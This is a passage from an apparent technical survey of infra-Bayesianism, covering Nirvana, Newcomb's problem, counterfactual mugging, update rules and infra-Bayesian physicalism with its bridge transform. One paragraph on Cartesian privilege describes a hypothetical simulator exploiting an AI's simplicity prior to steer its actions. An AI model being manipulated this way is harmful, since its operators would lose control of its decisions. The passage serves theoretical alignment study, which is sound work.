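Kosoy and Appel introduce *Nirvana*, a special observation that ends the history and counts as an infinite reward. The agent goes to Nirvana whenever its action contradicts the prediction. Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so he never picks a prediction that the agent's action will contradict.

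| Scoring | Agent takes | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain worst case | Closed box only | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain worst case | Both boxes | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| With Nirvana | Closed box only | 10 | Nirvana | 10 |
| With Nirvana | Both boxes | Nirvana | 1 | 1 |

The agent now takes only the closed box. It doesn't do this to reach Nirvana, because every hypothesis must allow Murphy to avoid Nirvana whatever the agent's policy.

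A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, an introduction to this decision rule, suspected that using Nirvana amounts to evidential decision theory, which judges each action by what it would be evidence for. An evidential decision theorist who dismissed the worlds where the predictor is wrong would also one-box. The two rules agree in this problem but differ in counterfactual mugging, the subject of the next section.

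Another reader asked how to decide which environments belong in the set. If we add one in which the closed box is empty regardless of any prediction, one-boxing again guarantees only 0 and two-boxing guarantees 1, so the agent goes back to taking both boxes. To avoid this, we have to make the empty box a separate hypothesis with its own weight, like the meteor in the earlier example. The agent can then use experience to choose between the two hypotheses. Although Nirvana never occurs, the Newcomb hypothesis still implies that the closed box will be full whenever the agent takes it alone, so the agent could refute the hypothesis by taking only that box and finding it empty once.

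*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* proves that Nirvana is also optional in problems like this one. The agent can work directly with a belief function, which here assigns 10 to one-boxing and 1 to two-boxing. This answers the complaint that infinite rewards are ugly. But it also shows that much of the solution is in the hypothesis, because an agent that already has this function only needs to pick the larger number.

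### When both boxes are transparent

The construction depends on the agent being able to expose a false prediction, which it sometimes can't do. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* analyses the transparent version of the problem, in which the agent sees whether the main box contains $100 before it chooses. The other box contains $1. The predictor, Omega, fills the main box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full.

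Suppose the agent's policy is to take one box if the main box is full and both if it's empty. A perfect predictor would fill the box, and the agent would get $100. But Murphy can pick the copy of the environment with the prediction "takes both boxes in either case". Omega then leaves the main box empty. The agent sees this, takes both boxes as predicted, and gets $1. The prediction is wrong about what the agent would have done with a full box, but the agent never sees one, so it never reaches Nirvana.

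For each policy, the table gives the result with a perfect Omega, the guarantee that the Nirvana construction assigns, and the guarantee if Omega fills or empties the box by mistake 1% of the time.

| If full | If empty | Perfect Omega | Guarantee, no errors | Guarantee, 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Both | $100 | $1 | $99.01 |
| One box | One box | $100 | $0 | $99.00 |
| Both | Both | $1 | $1 | $2.00 |
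| Both | One box | $0 | $0 | $1.01 |

Without errors, the best policy ties with always taking both boxes, so the maximin rule doesn't distinguish an agent that should get $100 from one that should get $1. A 1% error rate breaks the tie. If Murphy picks the false prediction, the agent now has a 1% chance of seeing a full box anyway, in which case it takes that box alone and goes to Nirvana. A 1% chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so Murphy has to predict the agent correctly.

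The infinite reward matters here. The sequence's other option is for Nirvana to give the maximum reward of 1 at every later step. This is mathematically cleaner and fits learning theory better, but it can be too weak when the test is unlikely or far in the future. In this example, Nirvana would have to be worth more than $9,802 to stop Murphy from using the false prediction, or about $990,000 if Omega erred only once in 10,000 rounds. With a smaller reward, the agent might still choose correctly, but the guarantee it calculated would be too low.

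The agent's mistakes can have the same effect as Omega's. If the agent sometimes acts against its intention, and Omega predicts both the intention and the slips, a false prediction about the intention always has some chance of being detected.

A further problem arises if the agent knows only that the error rate is between 0 and 1%. For every positive rate, the false prediction gives the agent an infinite expected reward. At a rate of exactly zero, it gives $1, so Murphy would choose zero. The post's remedy is to say that an event with probability zero can still be possible, and to count Nirvana as infinitely valuable whenever it is possible in this sense. Murphy then avoids the false prediction even when Omega never errs. This works, but it amounts to adding a rule that an untestable prediction counts as tested.

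### Pseudocausality

*Pseudocausality* is the condition that separates the two kinds of problem. Roughly, the environment may depend on the policy only in situations that occur with positive probability. Formally, let Θ(π) be the set of results that Murphy can bring about when the agent has policy π, where each result is a measure over histories, possibly with a constant added. Pseudocausality requires that if a result belongs to Θ(π), and another policy π′ takes the same actions as π in every history the result makes possible, then the result also belongs to Θ(π′).

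Transparent Newcomb with a perfect Omega violates pseudocausality. An agent that always takes both boxes can find the box empty and take both. An agent that takes one box when it's full and both when it's empty would act the same way on seeing an empty box, so pseudocausality requires this result to be possible for that agent too, but a perfect Omega always fills the box for that agent. When Omega sometimes errs, the box is sometimes full and sometimes empty under every policy, so any difference between two policies shows up in the agent's actions with positive probability.

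Perfect predictors don't always cause this trouble. Suppose a blackmailer threatens only people he expects to pay, and a threatened agent loses 10 by paying or 50 by refusing. An agent whose policy is to refuse never receives a threat. Murphy could pick the prediction that the agent pays, but then the agent would receive the threat and refuse, showing that the prediction was false. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* explains that refusing blackmail makes a bad situation worse in order to prevent it, while leaving $1 behind in transparent Newcomb makes a good situation worse in order to bring it about. In transparent Newcomb, a false prediction can keep the agent out of the good situation forever.

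The post classifies ordinary Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and Death in Damascus as pseudocausal. For problems that aren't pseudocausal, one can use the zero-probability rule or a belief function that doesn't come from a set of environments.

Either way, the theory requires that changes to the policy in the distant future have only a small effect on what happens now. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, Omega's decision to fill the box can depend on whether it predicts one-boxing for the next 100 rounds, but not on whether it predicts one-boxing for all time. The theory uses this condition to prove that an optimal policy exists. It also assumes that the agent remembers its past, which excludes the puzzle of the absent-minded driver, who can't tell which of two exits he has reached.

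Within these limits the post has a general theorem. Let S be a set of environments that may depend on the policy, with the same limit on distant influence for all of them. After translation into a belief function Θ, the best policies are the same:

argmax over π of inf over e in S of E(π, e)[U] = argmax over π of E_Θ(π)[U].

Here E(π, e)[U] is the expected utility of policy π in environment e, and E_Θ(π)[U] is the worst-case expected utility among the results in Θ(π). If S contains only one environment, the agent behaves as *updateless decision theory* (UDT) recommends. Under UDT, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent selects a whole policy by how well it does from the start. This theorem is the basis for Kosoy's claim on AXRP that infra-Bayesianism solves Newcomb's problem and most similar paradoxes. The theorem covers a very wide range of problems, but it assumes that the agent already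 has the right hypothesis.

### The 2026 experiment

Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian agent on Newcomb's problem with the same payoffs of 10 and 0 for one-boxing and 11 and 1 for two-boxing. The agent chooses a probability p of one-boxing. A predictor with accuracy α reads p and predicts one-boxing with probability

q = αp + (1 − α)(1 − p).

The predictor predicts one-boxing exactly as often as the agent one-boxes when α = 1, and guesses at random when α = 0.5. The agent's expected reward is 10q + (1 − p), because it gets 10 if the predictor has filled the closed box, which happens with probability q, and 1 more if it takes both boxes, which happens with probability 1 − p.

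Raising p from 0 to 1 raises q by 2α − 1, so the agent's expected payoff rises by 10(2α − 1) from the closed box and falls by 1 from the open one. The gain and the loss are equal at α = 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.9, always one-boxing yields 9 and always two-boxing yields 2. At 0.52, one-boxing yields 5.2 and two-boxing yields 5.8. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose optimally, one-boxing above an accuracy of 0.55 and two-boxing below it.

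Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. As they acknowledge, this left nothing to learn, and the agent never updated its beliefs. The hypothesis depends directly on the policy, so the program didn't need Nirvana. There was also no Knightian uncertainty, so the worst case was the expected reward. Any program that maximizes 10q + (1 − p) would make the same choice. The result confirms that the code works, but it is weak evidence for infra-Bayesianism as an approach to Newcomb's problem.

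They describe their agent as one-boxing "for the correct reason", unlike an evidential decision theorist, who on their account misunderstands the causal structure. But the formula they gave the agent already contained the correct structure. Comparing it with the learners that Bell and colleagues studied would also be unfair, because those learners have to find out how rewards work, while the infra-Bayesian agent starts with that information. With a perfect predictor and these payoffs, a value-based learner that converged would always two-box and get 1, while the infra-Bayesian agent gets 10. A more informative experiment would give an infra-Bayesian agent several hypotheses about the predictor, including one with no predictor, and measure how long it takes to start one-boxing.

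*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* considers an agent that repeatedly faces the opaque, transparent and noisy versions of Newcomb's problem. It models them as decision processes with hidden states, in which Murphy has some freedom over what happens next. It also states a theorem relating optimal behaviour in such a model to optimal behaviour in the original problem, given pseudocausality.

### Whether the five-and-ten problem is solved

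According to *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, "5-and-10 falls immediately". The agent's hypothesis assigns $5 to the policy of taking the $5 and $10 to the policy of taking the $10, so the agent takes the $10. It never has to calculate a probability conditional on an action it won't take, and it never looks for proofs about itself.

In the version with Nirvana, a fixed convention about false predictions replaces the logic that produced the spurious proof. The agent that reasons by proof gets into trouble because a false statement implies anything, including that the $10 bill is worth nothing. With Nirvana, if Murphy picks the prediction that the agent takes the $5 and the agent takes the $10 instead, the agent goes to Nirvana and can't draw arbitrary conclusions from the false prediction. The agent is therefore guaranteed $5 if it takes the $5 and $10 if it takes the $10.

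The post calls its treatment of these puzzles "cheating, in a sense", because it assumes the correct hypothesis and doesn't show that an agent could learn it. This assumption removes nearly all of the difficulty of the five-and-ten problem. Demski and Garrabrant asked how Emmy could construct a table of policies and payoffs when she knows her own code and can deduce which row will come true. Alexei already has such a table, and they never doubted that an agent with one could choose the larger payoff.

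Demski and Kosoy discussed a related puzzle in 2021, after Demski published a long post on counterfactuals. In the *troll bridge* problem, an agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow it up if an inconsistency in the agent's logic leads it to cross. An agent that trusts its proofs can show, again by Löb's theorem, that it would be blown up if it crossed, so it needlessly refuses to cross. Demski thought that a meaningful solution had to "respect logic", for example by assigning probability one to whatever the agent can prove with limited effort. Infra-Bayesianism doesn't do this, and he couldn't see how to make it do so.

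Kosoy asked for a concrete case in which an infra-Bayesian agent would fail because of this. Demski had none and didn't expect to find one. He objected that the puzzle is hard even to pose for an agent that doesn't reason logically. In the obvious translation, a troll blows up the bridge when the agent crosses as a random experiment. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* uses a similar version, in which the agent intends to cross and usually does. Demski found such translations too unlike the original to be interesting.

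Demski thought it quite plausible that infra-Bayesian agents would handle the troll bridge well, because they would eventually discard any hypothesis that led them to fail. But he thought that watching them do so would teach us little about the correct reasoning. A highly capable agent presumably reasons logically somewhere inside, and he wanted a theory of how that reasoning avoids the trap. He did not claim that alignment probably requires this kind of insight. Kosoy suggested studying the troll bridge with an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, the logic of statements about what is provable, but she didn't know what would come of it.

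It is reasonable to drop the five-and-ten problem by Kosoy's standard of guaranteed performance. An agent that has tried both bills knows what each is worth, and nobody has described a situation in which it would do worse by ignoring its own code. The problem remains by the survey's standard, because the theory avoids it by assuming the agent never reasons about its own code. This is possible only while the policy is an input to the hypothesis. A theory that treats the agent's own program as one of the computations in the world, as infra-Bayesian physicalism does, must again specify what it means for that program to have a different output.

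## Counterfactual mugging: updating without breaking earlier plans

In *counterfactual mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009, Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $1 million, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. The coin has landed heads, Omega has explained all this, and the agent must decide whether to pay. The agent already knows it has missed the $1 million, whereas in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem it chooses before it sees what is in the closed box.

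Before the toss, an agent that pays can expect to gain $499,950 on average, while one that refuses gains nothing. After heads, paying only costs $100. A causal decision theorist refuses because the payment will cause nothing good. An evidential decision theorist also refuses, because the coin has already landed heads and paying can't be evidence of a coming million. Kosoy pointed out on AXRP that such agents would bind themselves to pay if they had the chance before the toss. Without an external way to commit, they abandon the plan once they see heads.

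### Keeping a secret

Demski and Garrabrant use a card game to show that the difficulty can arise without a supernatural predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's own penalties make it best for him to state what he believes. He can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

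Suppose Alice draws a Low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if Alice is the kind of player who shows Low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is High, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a High card. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always says 1/2 and she always loses 25 cents. So by hiding a Low card, Alice gives up 25 cents to save 75 cents in the case where the card is High. She already knows that the card isn't High, just as the agent in the mugging knows that the coin didn't land tails.

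Alice and the mugged agent can interpret the evidence correctly and still lose money by following the usual procedure, which is to discard the possibilities that the evidence rules out and do what is best in the rest. This is why Demski and Garrabrant think an agent sometimes needs *observation counterfactuals*, conclusions about what would have happened if it had observed something else.

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent instead keeps to the policy that looked best at the start, so it pays Omega, and Alice hides her card. Demski and Garrabrant call UDT elegant but object that the earlier self has to foresee every situation that might arise. An agent smaller than its world will think of possibilities that its earlier self never considered, and UDT doesn't specify what the earlier self would have wanted in those cases.

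UDT also leaves open how to handle mathematical facts. Suppose Omega uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, with an odd digit counting as heads. A Bayesian prior gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so if the digit is odd, paying looks like a pure loss from the start. Yet an agent that hasn't calculated the digit would gladly commit to paying. Demski and Garrabrant list this problem, *logical updatelessness*, as open.

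### Why separate updates break a plan

An infra-Bayesian agent could also choose a whole policy in advance and never update, but Diffractor and Vanessa wanted an update rule as well. Their first condition for it was *dynamic consistency*, which means that if two policies differ only in what the agent does after some observation, the one that looks better beforehand should still look better after that observation. Credal sets make this hard to achieve even when nothing in the world predicts the agent.

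In the example, the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". In the COPY environment, it gets 1 for naming the side that the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 whatever it says when the coin shows tails. When the coin shows heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has no probabilities for which environment it is in.

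| Policy | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the side the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Name the other side | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best policy is to say "tails" every time. If the coin lands heads, the agent updates each environment separately by Bayes' theorem. Both environments gave heads a probability of one half, so both stay in the set. Saying "heads" is worth 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, and these values are swapped for "tails". Either way the worst case is 0, so the agent no longer has any reason to follow its plan.

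The agent has lost track of what each environment would have given it on tails. If it says "tails" on tails, that branch contributes 0.5 to its expected reward in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so a bad result on heads would leave it with the lowest total in REVERSE HEADS. Adding these amounts back restores the plan, because saying "heads" now guarantees an expected reward of 0.25 and saying "tails" guarantees 0.5.

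### The update rule

An a-measure, which values a reward function g at m(g) + b, has room for this information in its constant b. Let L equal 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for all others. As Aryal and colleagues present it, the update replaces each a-measure as follows:

(m, b) → (m·L, b + m((1 − L)·g)).

The new measure m·L covers only the histories that remain possible. It keeps its reduced size, so an environment that gave the observation a probability of 1% now has a scale of 0.01. The agent adds the value it expected from the excluded histories to the constant. It then renormalizes the set so that a reward of 0 everywhere is worth 0 and a reward of 1 everywhere is worth 1. To do this, it subtracts one number from all the constants and divides everything by another, which doesn't change which action is best.

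Dynamic consistency takes one line to prove. After the update but before renormalization, the value of a policy with reward function g is the smallest value, among all the a-measures, of

m(L·g) + b + m((1 − L)·g) = m(g) + b.

The right-hand side is what the agent minimized before the observation. Nothing has changed, so the agent can't come to prefer a different policy.

The same formula shows why an ordinary Bayesian can forget the excluded branches. With one a-measure, the constant adds the same amount to the value of every action still available, and renormalization removes it, leaving Bayes' theorem. With two or more a-measures, the constants can differ and so affect which a-measure is the worst case.

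The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993. Their version uses preferences between acts instead of a-measures. To compare two acts after an event, the agent extends both in the same way to the case where the event doesn't happen, and keeps the preference it had between the extended acts before the event. Kosoy credits them with the rule and regards combining it with reinforcement learning as the new part.

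### Paying Omega

A version of the mugging with smaller numbers illustrates the rule. The agent starts with 1 unit. On heads, Omega asks it to pay 1. On tails, the agent keeps its unit and receives 10 more if Omega predicted that it would pay. As in Newcomb's problem, the hypothesis contains a copy of the environment for each prediction, and an agent that proves a prediction false goes to Nirvana.

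The coin lands heads, which had probability 0.5 in both copies. In the copy where Omega predicts payment, the tails branch was worth 11, so the constant is 0.5 × 11 = 5.5. In the copy where Omega predicts refusal, the tails branch was worth 1, so the constant is 0.5. The heads branch adds 0 if the agent pays and 0.5 if it refuses, which is half of what it has left.

| Action after heads | Omega predicts payment | Omega predicts refusal | Guarantee |
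|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 5.5 + 0 = 5.5 | Nirvana | 5.5 |
| Refuse | Nirvana | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 1 |

The agent pays. Before the toss, a policy of paying was also worth 5.5 and a policy of refusing 1, so the two calculations agree exactly.

The agent needs both the constants and Nirvana in order to pay. An agent that discards the tails branch has constants of 0, so it refuses even with Nirvana, because paying leaves it with nothing and refusing leaves it with its unit. An agent that keeps the constants but has no Nirvana also refuses, because Murphy can then pick the copy where Omega predicts refusal whatever the agent does. Paying would then guarantee only 0.5, compared with 1 for refusing.

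Aryal and colleagues' program can carry out this kind of update, but they didn't test it on counterfactual mugging.

### What happens to the earlier self

UDT recommends paying only if one first accepts the principle of deferring to the earlier self. An infra-Bayesian agent pays without that principle, by updating according to the rule and then doing what looks best. This account is more precise than UDT's. Kosoy said on AXRP that nobody had given UDT a full mathematical definition before infra-Bayesianism.

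The update rule doesn't give an independent reason to want dynamic consistency, because Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy chose it for being dynamically consistent. One reader asked why, in the coin example, the past self should be right and the present self, who is indifferent, should be wrong. Kosoy replied that one could ask the same about Bayes' theorem, since a prior is subjective too. She added that regret bounds measure performance from the standpoint of the prior, so an algorithm designed to satisfy such a bound should stay consistent with that standpoint. That is a good reason for a learning theorist, but it won't persuade someone who doubts that the earlier standpoint is the right one.

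Some philosophers doubt that a conflict between a plan and a later choice makes the later choice irrational. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* defines dynamic consistency as the principle that one can rationally choose a plan if and only if one can rationally carry it out. A causal decision theorist in the mugging can refuse to carry out a plan that looked best before the toss, even if their basic desires stay the same, they update by Bayes' theorem, and they know that they will choose rationally at every step. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds one version of the principle highly implausible for causal decision theory, because some plans maximize expected utility only as long as you believe you won't choose them.

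The rule also makes beliefs depend on values. A Bayesian can update before deciding what it wants, but an infra-Bayesian agent can't calculate the constants without its reward function and what it would have done in the branches that didn't happen. Suppose the agent in the coin example would foolishly have said "heads" on tails. The constants are then 0 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS, and its best response to heads is to say "heads" too, which guarantees 0.25 instead of 0. So two agents with the same prior, goals and evidence can end up with different beliefs because they would have acted differently in a branch that didn't happen. In this respect the rule falls short of the Bayesian foundations that the survey hopes to match, because Bayesian theory keeps belief separate from choice.

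Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked what this means for someone who converts to infra-Bayesianism at 40. Kosoy hadn't considered the question, but her first answer was that they should choose as if they had been infra-Bayesian since birth, with their actual past behaviour as a constraint.

Partial hypotheses answer part of Demski and Garrabrant's objection about foresight. The earlier self doesn't have to describe every situation in detail, because a credal set can leave most of the details open. But it still needs a hypothesis that covers the situation usefully, and it must estimate the value of branches it will never see. The update rule doesn't make those estimates easier to compute. For the version with a digit of π, Kosoy proposed letting the agent run programs on a computer that it treats as part of its environment. The result of a calculation then becomes an observation, like a coin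 toss.

### A mugging that happens once

Kosoy considers a decision problem solved if an agent can build a model of it that leads to the right actions. She finds this easiest to imagine when the agent plays the same game repeatedly. She claims on AXRP that if the game is finite and pseudocausal, and the agent's prior includes the relevant hypothesis, its payoff will converge to UDT's. Counterfactual mugging is such a game because the agent's response to heads affects what happens on tails, and heads has a positive probability.

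Kosoy sees pseudocausality as a fairness condition. Every decision theory needs one, since one can always invent an Omega that punishes agents for using a particular theory. She wasn't certain that pseudocausality correctly separates fair problems from unfair ones.

Repetition makes paying much easier to defend. Over 1,000 rounds, an agent that always pays expects 5,500 units and one that always refuses expects 1,000. Each side of the coin comes up about 500 times, so an agent that pays on heads also collects the rewards on tails. It can also test the mugging hypothesis, which is false if the agent keeps paying and gets nothing extra on tails. But even an agent that ignores excluded branches may pay, if it concludes that Omega rewards people who have paid before. If the coin lands heads in the last round, that agent refuses because its record can no longer earn it rewards, while an infra-Bayesian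 agent that believes the mugging hypothesis still pays.

The philosophers' puzzle consists only of that last round, and the learnability condition doesn't apply to it. As γ approaches 1, the weight of any single round goes to zero, so an agent can refuse Omega once, or a hundred times, and still learn the class. If the decision had permanent consequences, the mistake would keep its weight, but the agent would have no chance to learn from it, as with the two unmarked buttons.

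In a single round, then, the prior determines whether the agent pays. Suppose the agent also considers the hypothesis that Omega never gives anyone anything. Under that hypothesis, paying is worth 0.5 and refusing is worth 1. The agent pays if the mugging hypothesis has a weight of more than 10%. If it puts both hypotheses into one credal set instead, paying guarantees only 0.5, so it refuses. If it gives equal weight to the mugging hypothesis and to one in which Omega rewards people who would refuse, paying is worth 3 on average and refusing 3.5, so again it refuses. Seeing heads doesn't help it choose between these hypotheses, because they all give heads the same probability.

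A defender of the learning approach can answer that no real agent meets Omega without any relevant experience. An agent that is confident the offer is genuine must have a reason, such as having watched Omega deal with others or having heard about Omega from someone reliable. Its prior could connect those cases to its own. If we stipulate that the agent knows the rules, then the mugging hypothesis has nearly all the weight, and the update rule recommends paying even in a single round, though no learnability theorem supports that recommendation.

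Someone who would refuse to pay can accept every number in that calculation and still object to counting the tails branch, since the agent now knows it didn't happen. Kosoy's own argument for regret bounds in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives this objection some support, because it relies on the fact that we live in only one universe. An agent that pays in a one-off mugging does well on average over the two possible results of the coin toss but loses money in the one that occurred. The average describes what the agent actually earns only when the game is repeated, so that both results occur in the same universe.

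The usual reply is that decision theory is meant to work out ahead of time how to act, so one should compare ways of deciding by how well they do across all the situations an agent might face. By that measure the agent that pays does better, even if it has never met Omega before and made no promises. This is an argument for judging agents from the earlier standpoint, which the update rule already assumes.

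## Naturalized induction: working out which computations the universe runs

An infra-Bayesian agent can take one box and pay Omega because its hypotheses describe how the world depends on its policy. But the policy is still an input from outside the world, and the hypotheses needn't include the brain or computer that carries it out. *Naturalized induction* requires an agent to treat its own computations as processes in the world. In 2021 Kosoy and Appel proposed a solution, *infra-Bayesian physicalism*.

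### Bridge rules

Rob Bensinger, who described the problem in a series of blog posts, gives the example of an agent called Cai, which sees four coloured patches at a time and wants to predict the next four. Cai supposes that it is a tile in a small grid, that the tiles change according to fixed laws, and that the patches show the states of its four neighbours. Because the laws describe tiles and Cai sees colours, it also needs a *bridge rule* to test them, such as "black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow and grey tiles look magenta".

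Cai may be able to explain the same colours equally well with complicated laws and a simple bridge rule or with simple laws and a complicated bridge rule, but the two explanations predict different colours later on. If Cai allows any bridge rule, it can believe that the universe is a single apricot whose atoms each have a separate link to some experience. If it accepts only the simplest possible bridge rule, it will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own experiences. Cai also needs bridge rules for its own hardware to predict its own behaviour.

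Each of AIXI's hypotheses combines laws and bridge rules in one program. A program that simulates physics also has to find AIXI's camera among the simulated particles, read its pixels, and turn AIXI's actions into movements of its motors. It doesn't have to represent how AIXI chooses those actions.

### What Cartesian privilege costs

AIXI gives its own inputs and outputs a special place, which is called Cartesian privilege. As a result, its simplicity prior counts the length of both the laws of nature and the bridge rule, which translates physical states into observations. In a 2022 AXRP interview, Kosoy told Filan that the laws may be elegant, but the translation from quantum fields to what an eye sees is "something monstrous".

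She imagines an AI whose camera goes black because someone throws a towel over it. The AI might consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, and then one of the constants of nature changes. "All the pixels are black" is a short phrase in the language of AIXI's observations. If the exception adds 20 bits, this hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics, and the AI gets no evidence against it until the camera first goes black. In the language of particles, the exception would have to distinguish one camera from everything else in the universe, which might take hundreds of bits.

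Kosoy also thinks that such an agent can't make sense of theories about its origins. We accept evolution partly because it explains why we exist, and we use it to predict, for instance, that bacteria will become resistant to antibiotics. An agent that describes everything in terms of its own experience takes its existence for granted, so it has no need for a theory that explains it.

A stranger problem could arise if a powerful agent in some hypothetical universe ran simulations of the AI's surroundings and stored the AI's observations somewhere easy to find. The bridge rule for the simulation would then be shorter than the one for the real world. If this shortened the whole hypothesis by 100 bits, the AI would start out considering the simulation about 10^30 times as likely as the real world. The simulator could use this to influence what the AI does.

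If a bridge rule takes 1,000 bits to describe, a Bayesian predictor loses at most about 1,000 bits of accuracy in total by having to learn it. Kosoy and Appel accept this for prediction but argue that an agent that acts can lose far more for each extra bit, as in the password game. Their warning is fair, but the password game is a worst case, and nobody has shown that bridge rules are as hard to learn as passwords.

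### Hypotheses about physics and computations

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a hypothesis describes the universe from no particular point of view. It relates two sets, which Kosoy and Appel call Γ and Φ.

Γ contains every way that a finite list of programs could turn out, given a finite set of possible outputs. Each element y of Γ assigns one output to every program, so with three programs that output 0 or 1, Γ has eight elements. Only one of them is mathematically correct, but an agent with limited computing power doesn't know which. y also assigns outputs to programs that never finish. Kosoy told Filan that this is harmless because the agent will never get any evidence about those outputs.

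Φ contains the possible states of the physical universe, where a "state" can be a whole history. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, so one hypothesis can describe tiles and another quantum fields.

The hypothesis Θ is an infradistribution over pairs (y, x), where y is in Γ and x is in Φ, so it can link the two. For example, if a computer displays the result of a program, Θ allows only pairs in which the number on the screen in x is the program's output in y.

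Kosoy and Appel use losses instead of rewards, so Murphy maximizes expected loss. They represent Θ as a closed, convex set of measures, each with total weight at most 1. If a measure is in the set, so is every smaller one. The missing weight causes no loss, so it works like Nirvana.

### The bridge transform

The *bridge transform* takes Θ and returns a set Br(Θ) of measures over triples (y, α, x). The new element α is the subset of Γ containing all the ways computations could turn out that the physical facts leave open. If a program outputs 0 in every member of α, that fact is *physically manifest*, which roughly means that the universe runs the program. If α is the whole of Γ, no fact about computations is manifest.

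A measure θ over triples belongs to Br(Θ) if it meets two conditions:

- every triple (y, α, x) to which θ gives positive weight has y in α;
- for every function s from Γ to Γ, pr(χ · s∗θ) is in Θ.

In the latter condition, s∗θ is the measure we get from θ by replacing y with s(y) in each triple and keeping α and x fixed. Multiplying by χ deletes the triples in which s(y) is not in α. Then pr drops α, which leaves a measure over pairs that we can compare with Θ. The idea is that if the physical facts don't determine a program's output, we should be able to change the output, keep the physical facts fixed, and still have something that the hypothesis allows.

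For example, suppose there is only one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and the physical universe is one bit. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output. In the *copying universe* the bit always equals the output, so Θ contains every measure on the (output, bit) pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1). In the *constant universe* the bit is always 0, so Θ contains every measure on (0, 0) and (1, 0).

When the output and the bit in a triple are both 0, the output is manifest if α = {0} and not manifest if α = {0, 1}. A function s that leaves 0 unchanged gives the pair (0, 0), which both universes allow. The table shows what happens if s changes the output to 1.

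| Universe | α | After changing the output to 1 | In Br(Θ)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | {0} | Deleted, because 1 is not in α | Yes |
| Copying | {0, 1} | Pair (1, 0), which Θ forbids | No |
| Constant | {0} | Deleted, because 1 is not in α | Yes |
| Constant | {0, 1} | Pair (1, 0), which Θ allows | Yes |

The same check rules out α = {0, 1} in the copying universe when the output is 1, since changing the output to 0 gives the forbidden pair (0, 1). Every measure in Br(Θ) gives such triples zero weight, so the output must be manifest in the copying universe, though it doesn't have to be in the constant universe.

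The program may still be running, however, because the transform can establish that the universe runs a program but never that it doesn't. Kosoy and Appel accept this because a more detailed description of the constant universe might include a second bit that depends on the program's output. They want added physical detail to narrow the agent's uncertainty about which programs are running, and it couldn't do that if the less detailed hypothesis had already ruled the program out.

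For an intermediate case, suppose the bit is 0 with probability 0.9 if the output is 0, and with probability 0.3 if the output is 1. The two distributions overlap by 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, which is the highest probability that Br(Θ) allows for the program not running. The universe can also contain a joint fact about the outputs of several programs. If the bit records only whether two programs have the same output, then it's manifest whether they agree, but neither output is manifest by itself.

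An agent with several hypotheses has to transform each one separately before using its prior to combine them. Combining them first could lose information. For example, suppose that the bit always equals the output in one universe and is always the opposite in another. The output is manifest in each universe. But in an even mixture of the two over the same Φ, the bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the output is, so the output need not be manifest.

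The definition doesn't provide a practical way to calculate the answer, because the number of functions s to check grows from four with one program to 256 with two and more than 16 million with three. The definition may not be final either. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2024) remarks that allowing every function from Γ to Γ seems somewhat unnatural, given that Γ consists of outputs of separate programs. Kosoy and Appel justify the definition mostly by its mathematical properties.

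### Why ordinary probabilities don't work

Both toy universes leave the program's output open without assigning probabilities to it. A reader asked whether ordinary probability theory could be used instead. Kosoy replied that it couldn't, because the transform would then count more or less every program as running.

The simplest case is a program whose output the agent already knows. Suppose the agent is in the constant universe and is certain that the output is 0, so Θ allows only the pair (0, 0). Changing the output to 1 gives (1, 0), which Θ does not allow, so α = {0, 1} fails the test. The output therefore counts as manifest, even though the physical bit does not depend on it. As Kosoy put it, if you ask whether the universe is running 2 + 2, the answer is always yes.

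If each output has a probability of one half, Θ allows a weight of at most 1/2 on each of the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 0). Suppose θ has a total weight of 1, all of it on triples with α = {0, 1}. The function that changes every output to 0 then puts a weight of 1 on the pair (0, 0), twice what Θ allows. A similar calculation shows that the output is manifest in every θ in Br(Θ) with a total weight of 1, so only measures with a smaller total weight can leave it open.

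So the agent can meaningfully ask whether the universe runs a program, including its own, only if it has Knightian uncertainty about that program. Kosoy doesn't find this surprising, since an agent inside the universe faces non-realizability anyway.

### How the agent finds itself

The agent's program takes a history of actions and observations and returns an action. The agent can know its own program because *quining*, a standard trick, lets any program obtain its own source code. The agent can then use the bridge transform to work out whether the universe in a given hypothesis runs this program, and on which histories.

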